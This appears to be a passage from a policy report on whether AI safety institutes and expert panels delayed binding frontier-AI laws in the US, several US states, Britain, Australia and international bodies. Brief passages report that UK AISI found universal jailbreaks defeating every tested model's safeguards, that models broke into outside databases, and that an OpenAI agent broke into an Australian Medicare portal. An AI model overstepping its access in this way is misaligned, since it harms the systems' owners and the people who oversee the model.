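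Putting CAISI in statute would make it harder for a president to close it or quietly change its job. The bill would not force developers to cooperate, since it largely lets the centre continue its current work. It also orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. That postpones the most consequential question until after the study, though Congress might not have answered it sooner without the bill.

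The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is more ambitious. It would give CAISI $100 million, move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations, an example of process regulation as the term was used in the earlier debate over evidence.

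By July the two representatives had not introduced the whole draft and were trying to pass parts of it separately. According to Transformer, a clause overriding state laws had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. The clause was too broad for most Democrats, so the obstacle was a dispute about who should regulate AI, not a shortage of auditing methods.

The September accord, in which six companies promised to hire external auditors, could help the auditing provision or make it seem unnecessary. The survey experiments by Dana and Nadler and by Malhotra and colleagues give some reason to expect either effect.

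Neither proposal would make federal evaluation compulsory. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and fine those who released a model without doing so. It has not become law. The bill would place the programme outside CAISI, so its sponsors evidently saw no need to wait for the existing centre to perfect its methods.

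### Was anything postponed?

Nobody in the Trump administration promised a binding testing rule or set a date for one, so CAISI had no scheduled decision to postpone. The 60-day deadline in the June order was for a voluntary framework, and the accord mentions legislation only as something that might make sense later. The closest case to a testing body displacing a binding rule is Biden's reporting duty, which the government dropped while keeping the testing body. But Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order and would very probably have done so even if the institute had never existed.

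Those responsible have argued that binding rules would hold back American companies and that self-policing is enough. They have not usually blamed unfinished technical work. Officials did ask OpenAI to wait while they built a testing framework, but that was a reason to delay a model, not binding rules. If the administration starts to say in 2027 that legislation must wait for Clayton's force or the science advisers, the answer to this question will change.

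The export controls show that a binding decision can come much sooner when it doesn't depend on a technical body. Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5 came out. But the comparison has serious limits, because a temporary order against one company is far easier to issue than a general rule. The controls lasted 18 days, and their legal basis might not have held up in court. A testing law would need money, staff, a definition of the models it covered and a majority in Congress.

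The federal government has made one binding decision about access to frontier models and has since withdrawn it. Developers have no general federal duty to submit models for testing, and the relevant bills leave the outcome open. The evidence that CAISI caused the lack of such a duty is weak. Its existence may have made it easier for politicians to say that the government was already checking the most powerful models, but the same politicians stopped its publications and ignored it when they wanted to act quickly. If the administration had been relying on the centre to excuse the lack of a law, it would have had good reason to make the centre look more impressive.

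## State laws in California, New York, Illinois and Colorado

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but three states have. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the first in September 2025. New York's followed in December and Illinois's in July 2026. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Colorado had earlier enacted a different kind of AI law, then postponed it.

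California is the best-documented case of an expert panel followed by a statute. Governor Newsom vetoed a strict bill by state senator Scott Wiener, appointed a panel, and signed a milder bill by Wiener exactly a year after the veto.

### The veto and the working group

Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. At the end of August, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

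Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gives unfinished technical work as one of several reasons for the veto. He wrote that a Californian law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was still developing and to risk analyses under way in state agencies. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought might give the public a false sense of security, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a risky setting. He added that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

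When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li and others would help develop guardrails, and he promised to work with the legislature in its next session, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The working group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and its final report on 17 June.

Newsom had wanted an empirical analysis of where frontier models were heading, but the report by Bommasani and colleagues was mostly a synthesis. They took their account of capabilities from the International AI Safety Report and developers' own documents, and drew lessons from the history of tobacco, energy and the internet. They took no position on any bill, but they found that the evidence of danger had grown since their March draft. In April, for instance, OpenAI had said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known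 biological threats.

Wiener introduced the second bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025, before the report came out, and legislators reworked it afterward. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

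### The two bills, duty by duty

The legal database AGORA reproduces both texts in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The information on SB 1047's penalties comes from an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | Working group's report |
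|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Warned against generic thresholds based on the developer |
| Liability for dangerous models | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | No equivalent; developers must follow their own framework and not mislead the public about it | Not among its principles |
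| Shutdown | Be able to shut a model down fully before training it | None | Not among its principles |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; developers disclose how far outsiders assessed a model | Favoured independent assessment |
| Published framework | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions, plus a report on each new model | Favoured publication |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Favoured compulsory reports from developers |
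| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation | Not among its principles |

The biggest difference is in the second row. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model gives expert help with making a biological weapon. SB 1047 would have prohibited release while the risk remained unreasonable. Under SB 53, the developer must publish a summary of its assessment and follow a framework it wrote itself, so the statute doesn't prevent release if that framework permits it.

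The bills' rules on incident reports also differ in more than their deadlines. SB 1047 would have required a report of stolen model weights even if nobody had yet been harmed, provided that the theft increased the risk of a disaster. SB 53 requires one only if the theft results in death or injury. SB 1047 would also have allowed a fine of $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computation, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

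### What SB 53 took from the experts

SB 53's opening findings praise the working group by name, and the Assembly committee's analysis traces several of the law's duties to the group's report. The published frameworks and the reports on each new model follow the group's call for disclosure, as does the incident reporting scheme, which is mandatory for developers and voluntary for the public. The group also stressed that danger can arise before release, and SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

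Legislators left out other parts of the group's advice. The group argued that developers know too little about their own models' risks to be the only ones assessing them, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Amendments published in September 2025, in the last days of the session, removed the audit requirement, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. In one of its principles, the group listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The statute's findings repeat that sentence almost word for word but omit third-party evaluations.

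The group also wanted a way to keep the thresholds up to date. An earlier draft let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers. The final law replaced that binding power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, starting in 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

### A lost year or a rescued law

The unfavourable reading is that Californians waited an extra year for a weaker law. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the veto of SB 1047 left developers of extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney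 General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the new law "does a little, not enough".

On the favourable reading, passing a modest law is better than failing to pass a strict one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as making voluntary corporate promises enforceable and building up the information that later policy will need. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the most demanding state bills have failed while bills closer to existing industry practice have become law.

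The working group seems to have caused little of the year's delay, which resulted from Newsom's veto of SB 1047. California's legislature had finished for the year when he vetoed the bill, and it sends most of its bills to the governor in September. Unless legislators had treated a replacement as urgent, it could hardly have become law much before autumn 2025, even without the group. The group may have made the veto easier to defend, because Newsom could reject the bill without appearing to reject regulation, but he had other objections and the bill had met heavy industry opposition.

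It also seems unlikely that missing evidence was his main concern. He had criticised SB 1047 for singling out the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same computation threshold and, against the group's advice, narrows its scope further by revenue. The two bills differ far more in how much they require of developers.

The legislature had a majority in both 2024 and 2025, so the group did not create one. The 2024 bill lacked only the governor's signature (the Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto). The group may well have helped to obtain that signature in 2025. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that SB 53 followed the group's approach and avoided the prescriptive mandates of the year before. Business associations that still objected asked for closer alignment with the group's report and quoted it to argue against the revenue threshold. A reference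 text that both sides accept helps a governor who wants to sign a bill. Still, SB 53 is mild enough that Newsom might have signed it in 2024 without any report.

### New York and Illinois

CSIS describes no expert panel behind New York's or Illinois's law, so they offer a rough comparison with California's SB 53, which had one. New York legislators introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, about nine months after its introduction. SB 53 also took almost nine months, so the panel's work doesn't seem to have slowed it.

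Hochul also wanted a narrower law, but she could get one more quickly because she often agrees to sign a bill only if legislators then amend it as she asks (New York Law Journal, 2025). She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She was objecting to the drafting and didn't ask anyone to wait for research. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

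By then the act had lost much of what SB 1047 had contained. Legislators had dropped a requirement for auditors before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text also omits the earlier ban on deploying high-risk models and the whistleblower protections. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the agreement with Hochul lowered the penalties and replaced thresholds based on computing cost with California's $500 million revenue test.

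New York's law is stronger than California's in one respect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The office could require more reporting without a new statute, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

New York thus ended up with a similar law without a panel of its own, though the law takes effect a year later than California's. That weakens the case for blaming California's experts for the weakness of SB 53, because industry opposition and a cautious governor were enough to produce the same result in New York. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Hochul's amendments deliberately copied California, so the working group indirectly influenced New York's law.

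Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. California and New York had both removed this duty. It was the experts' least successful recommendation in California, and Illinois hadn't commissioned those experts. Illinois legislators were already considering a frontier bill with annual audits by June 2025, when the California report mentioned it, so the idea took at least 13 months to become law.

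Federal attempts to override state laws seem to have had little effect on these dates. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) recounts that President Trump ordered federal agencies on 11 December to challenge state laws they considered too burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, SB 53 took effect on schedule, and Illinois legislated the following summer. The threat may have encouraged states to keep their laws similar and mild, but the dates can't show whether it did.

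### Colorado's postponed law

Colorado's law of May 2024 requires developers and users of AI systems involved in decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but publicly expressed reservations, and its requirements were to take effect on 1 February 2026.

The legislature also set up a task force to look for improvements before that date. Its February 2025 report largely sorted the disputed provisions by how close the parties were to agreement. An attempt to amend the law failed that May. In a special session in August, legislators couldn't agree on new wording and instead postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026.

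The task force finished its work six months before that vote, so unfinished expert work can't explain the postponement. Companies, consumer groups and legislators disagreed about who should bear which duties, and the task force's report had described that disagreement without resolving it. The task force may have encouraged opponents to treat an enacted law as still negotiable, but Polis's reservations had already done that.

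### Audits without enough auditors

AI does not yet have a profession that has agreed what an audit involves, as accounting does. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits while lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do.

Legislators have disagreed widely about how long the auditing profession needs, and nobody can say with much confidence who is right. SB 1047 would have allowed 15 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. The draft of SB 53 allowed more than four years, and Illinois allows about a year and a half.

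There is a good case for setting a deadline for audits before the auditors exist, because few firms will train specialists for work that no client has to buy. The number of audits should also be small. Using estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above the 10²⁶ threshold, from OpenAI and xAI. That is probably an undercount, since developers rarely publish their training compute, but even a few times as many models would not require a large profession. The difficulty is finding auditors who understand frontier models, can handle trade secrets safely and don't depend on the developer for their income. Financial independence may be the hardest condition to meet because there are so few clients.

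If suitable auditors are still scarce in 2028, Illinois could accept superficial audits or postpone the audit requirement, as the EU postponed its own requirements when its standards ran late. The Illinois law also imposes duties on auditors, who may face penalties, and CSIS fears this could deter independent researchers from becoming auditors. Virginia and Connecticut have recently enacted a different model, based on independent verification organisations.

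California could have encouraged more outside testing without requiring audits. The working group pointed out that developers' terms of service often forbid safety research, so outsiders who find flaws risk losing access or facing legal action. It discussed a legal safe harbour for them, which more than 350 researchers and advocates had called for in 2024. SB 53 doesn't include one, and its whistleblower protections exclude contractors, so they don't cover outside testers or auditors either.

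*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is an early assessment of SB 53. It calls the law a critical first step, but says that California must strengthen its system of outside evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 report, and one of that report's co-leads also co-wrote this paper, so their criticisms are more telling than those of detached observers would be.

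They report that models have exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. Many such break-ins would probably fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury or damage on a huge scale. California's first summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027, so there are no official figures yet on how many incidents go unreported.

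### The four questions, state by state

The answers for Colorado cover events only up to the postponement of August 2025.

| | California | New York | Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was a binding decision promised or scheduled? | Yes: the legislature had passed SB 1047, and Newsom promised to work on a replacement | Yes: the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 | No earlier promise known; the law now schedules audits for 2028 | Yes: the statute set 1 February 2026 |
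| Did those responsible cite unfinished technical work? | Yes, among other reasons | No: Hochul objected to the drafting | No sign of it in CSIS's account | Not mainly: the dispute was over who should bear which duties |
| Did a comparable rule without such work move sooner? | Yes: a law on disclosing training data passed in 2024 | No clear comparison | Partly: other duties begin in 2027, a year before audits | No: the whole law moved together |
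| What was the outcome? | A weaker law, a year later | A weaker law than the legislature first passed | A law with compulsory audits | A law adopted on time, with its start postponed by five months |

Newsom signed AB 2013, a training-data disclosure law, while he waited for evidence about catastrophic risks. But his veto of SB 1047 delayed its incident reporting and whistleblower protections for a year along with its harder duties, even though those two measures require little scientific evidence. Following Casper and colleagues' advice to adopt process rules quickly would have meant passing them separately in 2024.

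Newsom's 2026 experts proposed compulsory testing and an emergency shutdown power, which are close to duties in the bill he vetoed, so California may also debate those duties again.

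## Britain, Australia and the international panels

Britain set up the first AI safety institute in 2023, and in 2024 Labour promised a law on frontier AI. By December 2026 the government had not introduced one. Three prime ministers have held office in that time, and their governments have given quite different reasons for waiting.

### Britain's promises in order

The Conservative government linked the AI Safety Institute to its delay in regulating AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in an October 2023 speech and said in the same speech that Britain would not rush to regulate. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. In February 2024, his government's response to a consultation predicted that every country would eventually need AI legislation, once understanding of the risks had matured. The response set no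 date for legislation and no measurable test of when that understanding would be mature.

Labour saw no need to wait, and its 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the pledge. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, was more cautious. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, the government would only "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". A draft bill expected at the end of 2024 never appeared.

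Ministers had planned a narrow bill that would have made companies submit models like those behind ChatGPT to UK AISI for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. They delayed it in 2025 to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, planned a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright for the next parliamentary session. This tied a fairly simple testing requirement to a bitter dispute between AI companies and artists, including Elton John and Kate Bush, over training models on the artists' work.

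The comprehensive bill did not appear either. Computer Weekly complained in spring 2026 that ministers had also failed to publish a consultation they had announced the previous autumn, although the government had indicated that frontier AI needed primary legislation.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. In August his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that the government would consider binding rules if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In September Narayan wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration (Narayan, 2026).

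At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan responded to calls for a ban on superintelligence, AI that could surpass people and escape their control, by saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had effectively banned it already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid the training itself. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover models that companies train in America and sell in Britain.

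By 12 October Narayan's tone had changed. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he promised in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The accompanying statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), was more tentative. Ministers were considering how a cyber security bill already before the House of Lords might deal with loss of control over AI, for instance by having near misses reported. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

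On 30 November Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI advances, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The measures listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* do not include a bill on frontier AI.

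### Technical reasons and political ones

| Date | Decision | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to February 2024 | Sunak's government holds off binding rules | Nobody understands the risks well enough yet | Technical readiness |
| 2025 | Labour ministers delay the narrow testing bill | Staying in line with Washington; protecting investment | Foreign relations and growth |
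| 2025 | Kyle plans a wider bill for the next session | The law should also cover copyright | Scope of the bill |
| August 2026 | Narayan keeps voluntary testing | He would regulate if it stopped protecting the public | No need yet |
| Autumn 2026 | Narayan declines to ban superintelligence | Nobody could lawfully build it in Britain | No need |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham seeks a G20 agreement and announces no frontier bill | Nations must act together | International coordination |

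Only the first of these reasons concerns technical readiness, and Sunak had not promised a law. Once Labour had promised one, the explanation no longer included unfinished testing methods. The reported deference to Washington is also fairly believable, because it is an embarrassing reason. A minister looking for a respectable excuse would more likely have said that the science was not ready.

Outside observers mostly blame politics too. LabourList's contributor, who wanted the party to keep its promise, attributed the delay to "competing priorities". The law firm Lewis Silkin suspected a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulation makes other governments less willing to regulate (Davé, 2026, *AI Report Card Update!*).

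*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes an informal technology agreement between the two countries that came with £31 billion of promised investment from companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Talks on the deal resumed in February 2026 but remained stuck on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. Although the negotiations did not directly concern an AI bill, they gave ministers a reason to avoid adding to Washington's complaints.

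The institute may also have added to the delay indirectly. According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, former cabinet minister Darren Jones wrote in September that Britain's special access to American models through UK AISI was partly why the government would want to stay in step with the United States. If he is right, the institute discourages legislation because it depends on access that American companies and officials can withdraw. Better testing methods would not remove that reason for waiting, and might strengthen it by making the access more valuable.

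However, Labour's narrow bill was designed around UK AISI. Parliament can hardly require companies to submit models for government testing unless the government has people to test them. The institute therefore made a specific law possible, but it also gave ministers something to lose by passing it.

Narayan's position in August resembled an if-then commitment, but he never specified how anyone would know that voluntary testing had stopped protecting the public. In the next three months, the institute lost and regained access to important models, and it warned Burnham that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Neither event led to a bill, and because Narayan had set no threshold, nobody can show that the government ignored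 one.

### What UK AISI has achieved without powers

The institute has given ministers and the public a better view of frontier models than they could have had from the companies alone. In late 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. In 2025 one model also completed a hacking task that can require ten years of human experience.

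Britain's AI Security Institute also tested safeguards by trying to defeat them. The time its staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this was roughly a 40-fold improvement. The institute helped companies strengthen their safeguards, but the companies were already working on them, so the increase wasn't solely due to the institute. Its staff still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

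The institute's findings are advisory, but developers have used them to fix flaws in their products. The department says the trends report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". Ministers can still use the institute's evidence to argue for action, as Burnham did when he cited its November letter in his call for a G20 agreement.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agrees that the institute's work is invaluable. But its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee lists ten gaps, beginning with the lack of any official definition of acceptable risk.

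### Washington's request in September 2026

In August, Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told the Commons committee that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States.

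The institute suffered a second setback three weeks later, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. Kelly summarises reports that the White House's cyber office had asked both companies not to share them with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said it was standing policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The companies' reported refusals were therefore at least partly the result of their own government's request.

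On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan told Parliament that Britain had kept its access after several weeks of talks with the laboratories and the American government, some of them at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland. He said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reports of the American request had not mentioned Google.

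Britain lost access because of one request and regained it through diplomacy. Neither country changed its law, so the same thing could happen with the next model.

A British statute would have helped only partly. Parliament could make independent testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give a reluctant company a reason to cooperate. But it could not order the United States to allow a model's export, and Lutnick's export controls in June had shown how abruptly Washington could cut off foreign users. A developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments might simply keep its product off the British market. This is a serious practical reason for caution about a testing duty, though it applies much less to a duty to report incidents.

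### Pressure for a British law

More than 70 MPs and peers have asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The ban is in a private member's bill introduced by Labour MP Alex Sobel. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage the country's security. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives the bill little chance of passing without government support.

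The Commons committee's proposal is more likely to influence ministers because seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The present session runs into 2027, so even if ministers agreed, the bill would come about three years after the manifesto.

The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators of essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres and IT providers. A duty on AI developers to report serious incidents would need little more technical groundwork than the duty on hospitals, yet ministers have introduced only the duty on hospitals. The main difference is that the bill's duty falls on the likely victims of an attack,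 while a duty on developers would fall largely on American companies.

### Australia drops its guardrails and returns to them

In September 2024 Australia's industry department proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for advanced general-purpose models. They included risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. On the same day the department issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard whose first nine guardrails were almost identical. The tenth was a commitment to consult the people affected, which replaced the mandatory list's assessment to show that the organisation complied.

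The Australian government never turned the paper into a bill. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews had identified the gaps in existing law. In late November ministers announced an AI Safety Institute. About a week later, their National AI Plan relied on existing laws and left out the mandatory guardrails. In July 2026 the voluntary standard was still one of the country's two main AI policy instruments, neither of which was binding, according to Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia's AI Future*.

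This comes close to displacement as defined at the start. The government dropped a binding proposal, kept a voluntary version and founded a technical body within days. The timing suggests a link, but the institute had not yet started work, so it could not have persuaded anyone that rules were unnecessary. The Productivity Commission was mainly worried about holding back economic growth. It did ask the government to wait for unfinished analysis, but that analysis covered existing laws, not AI models. The institute looks more like a consolation for people who had wanted the guardrails than the reason the government dropped them.

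The policy lasted less than eight months. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would legislate national AI standards, and a new Office of AI in his department began drafting them. In Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*, Kimberlee Weatherall, an academic specialist in AI governance, said she was not surprised because voluntary standards clearly "aren't doing a lot". At that stage the announcement was mostly about data centres, copyright and jobs.

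The plan for frontier models followed an accident. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government only in September, as Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* recounts. On 10 November ministers accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced that they would legislate for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties. A company would have to:

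- keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluation of them;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish a safety and security framework;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", according to the ministers' statement in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The Commons committee wants much the same separation of testing from enforcement in Britain.

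None of the plan is law yet. As of November, the government had not published a draft bill, a threshold for which companies to cover, the size of the penalties or a start date. It expects to introduce the wider AI standards legislation in early 2027. Parliament could still weaken or reject the plan, and the Australian Computer Society has asked where the government will find enough people qualified to test the models.

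The two Australian proposals also differ in scope. The 2024 guardrails might well have covered a hospital that used an ordinary AI system to help with diagnoses, while the November 2026 duties would apply only to frontier AI companies. Australia may end up with a stricter rule for a much smaller group of companies, more than two years after the original paper.

Supporters of building capacity first can point out that Australia now has an institute to do the compulsory evaluations. But the institute's findings do not seem to have prompted the government's change of course. Albanese had already decided on mandatory standards, and then a company's mistake embarrassed the government into adding frontier safety to them.

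### Panels that advise many governments at once

The shared international bodies have even less connection to binding decisions, and governments designed them that way. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the summit chair's statement, the report would "not make policy or regulatory recommendations" but would inform governments' own policies. Around 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate advisers to it, and UK AISI provides the secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full reports in January 2025 and February 2026.

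The UN General Assembly placed similar limits on the scientific panel it created in August 2025. Its resolution calls for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and confines the panel to non-military AI. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its report to governments and other interested groups. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs of each Dialogue summarize what participants said, but the procedure includes no vote on limits for AI. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, governments could tighten existing limits after hearing from their experts.

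The third body began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU. Its members compare testing methods and run joint evaluations, but they cannot bind one another. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes its work fairly well and omits "safety", which the American and British governments had already removed from the names of their own institutes.

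### Was a treaty ever postponed?

The governments that set up these bodies had not scheduled a treaty on frontier AI, so there was none to postpone. The closest they came to missing a deadline was on risk thresholds. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. That summit took place in February 2025 and produced no thresholds, though they would not have been binding. The first gap the Commons committee identified, nearly two years later, was the absence of such thresholds in Britain.

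Technical difficulty may have contributed, since dangerous capabilities are hard to define precisely. But the French hosts also shifted the summit's emphasis toward investment and access to AI, and the United States and Britain both refused to sign even its general declaration.

States negotiated a binding AI treaty without waiting for these panels. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024, four months before the first full *International AI Safety Report*. Britain, the United States and the EU signed on the first day. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, contains no tests for frontier models and lets each country decide how to deal with private companies. It is a weak comparison for a treaty limiting dangerous models, which would require much more of its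 members.

More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, have since backed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They evidently think governments can require such testing without waiting for the science to advance further. Britain, the United States and China had not signed by late September 2026.

Burnham's Manchester Compact at least has a date, the G20 summit in November 2027, although he has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act. His four "guardrails" cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The government has not proposed making the compact legally binding. UK AISI is due to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

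### Facts before agreement

Defenders of the panels argue that governments cannot agree on a remedy while they disagree about the danger. The history of climate policy partly supports this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also avoids prescribing policy, published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted a framework treaty two years later. But they did not agree on binding emission cuts for rich countries until 1997, so agreement on the facts did not produce strong rules quickly.

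The ban on recommendations also helps keep rival governments involved. A panel that campaigned for a treaty would look partisan to any government that opposed one. Even a strict ban does not satisfy every government, since the United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members in February 2026.

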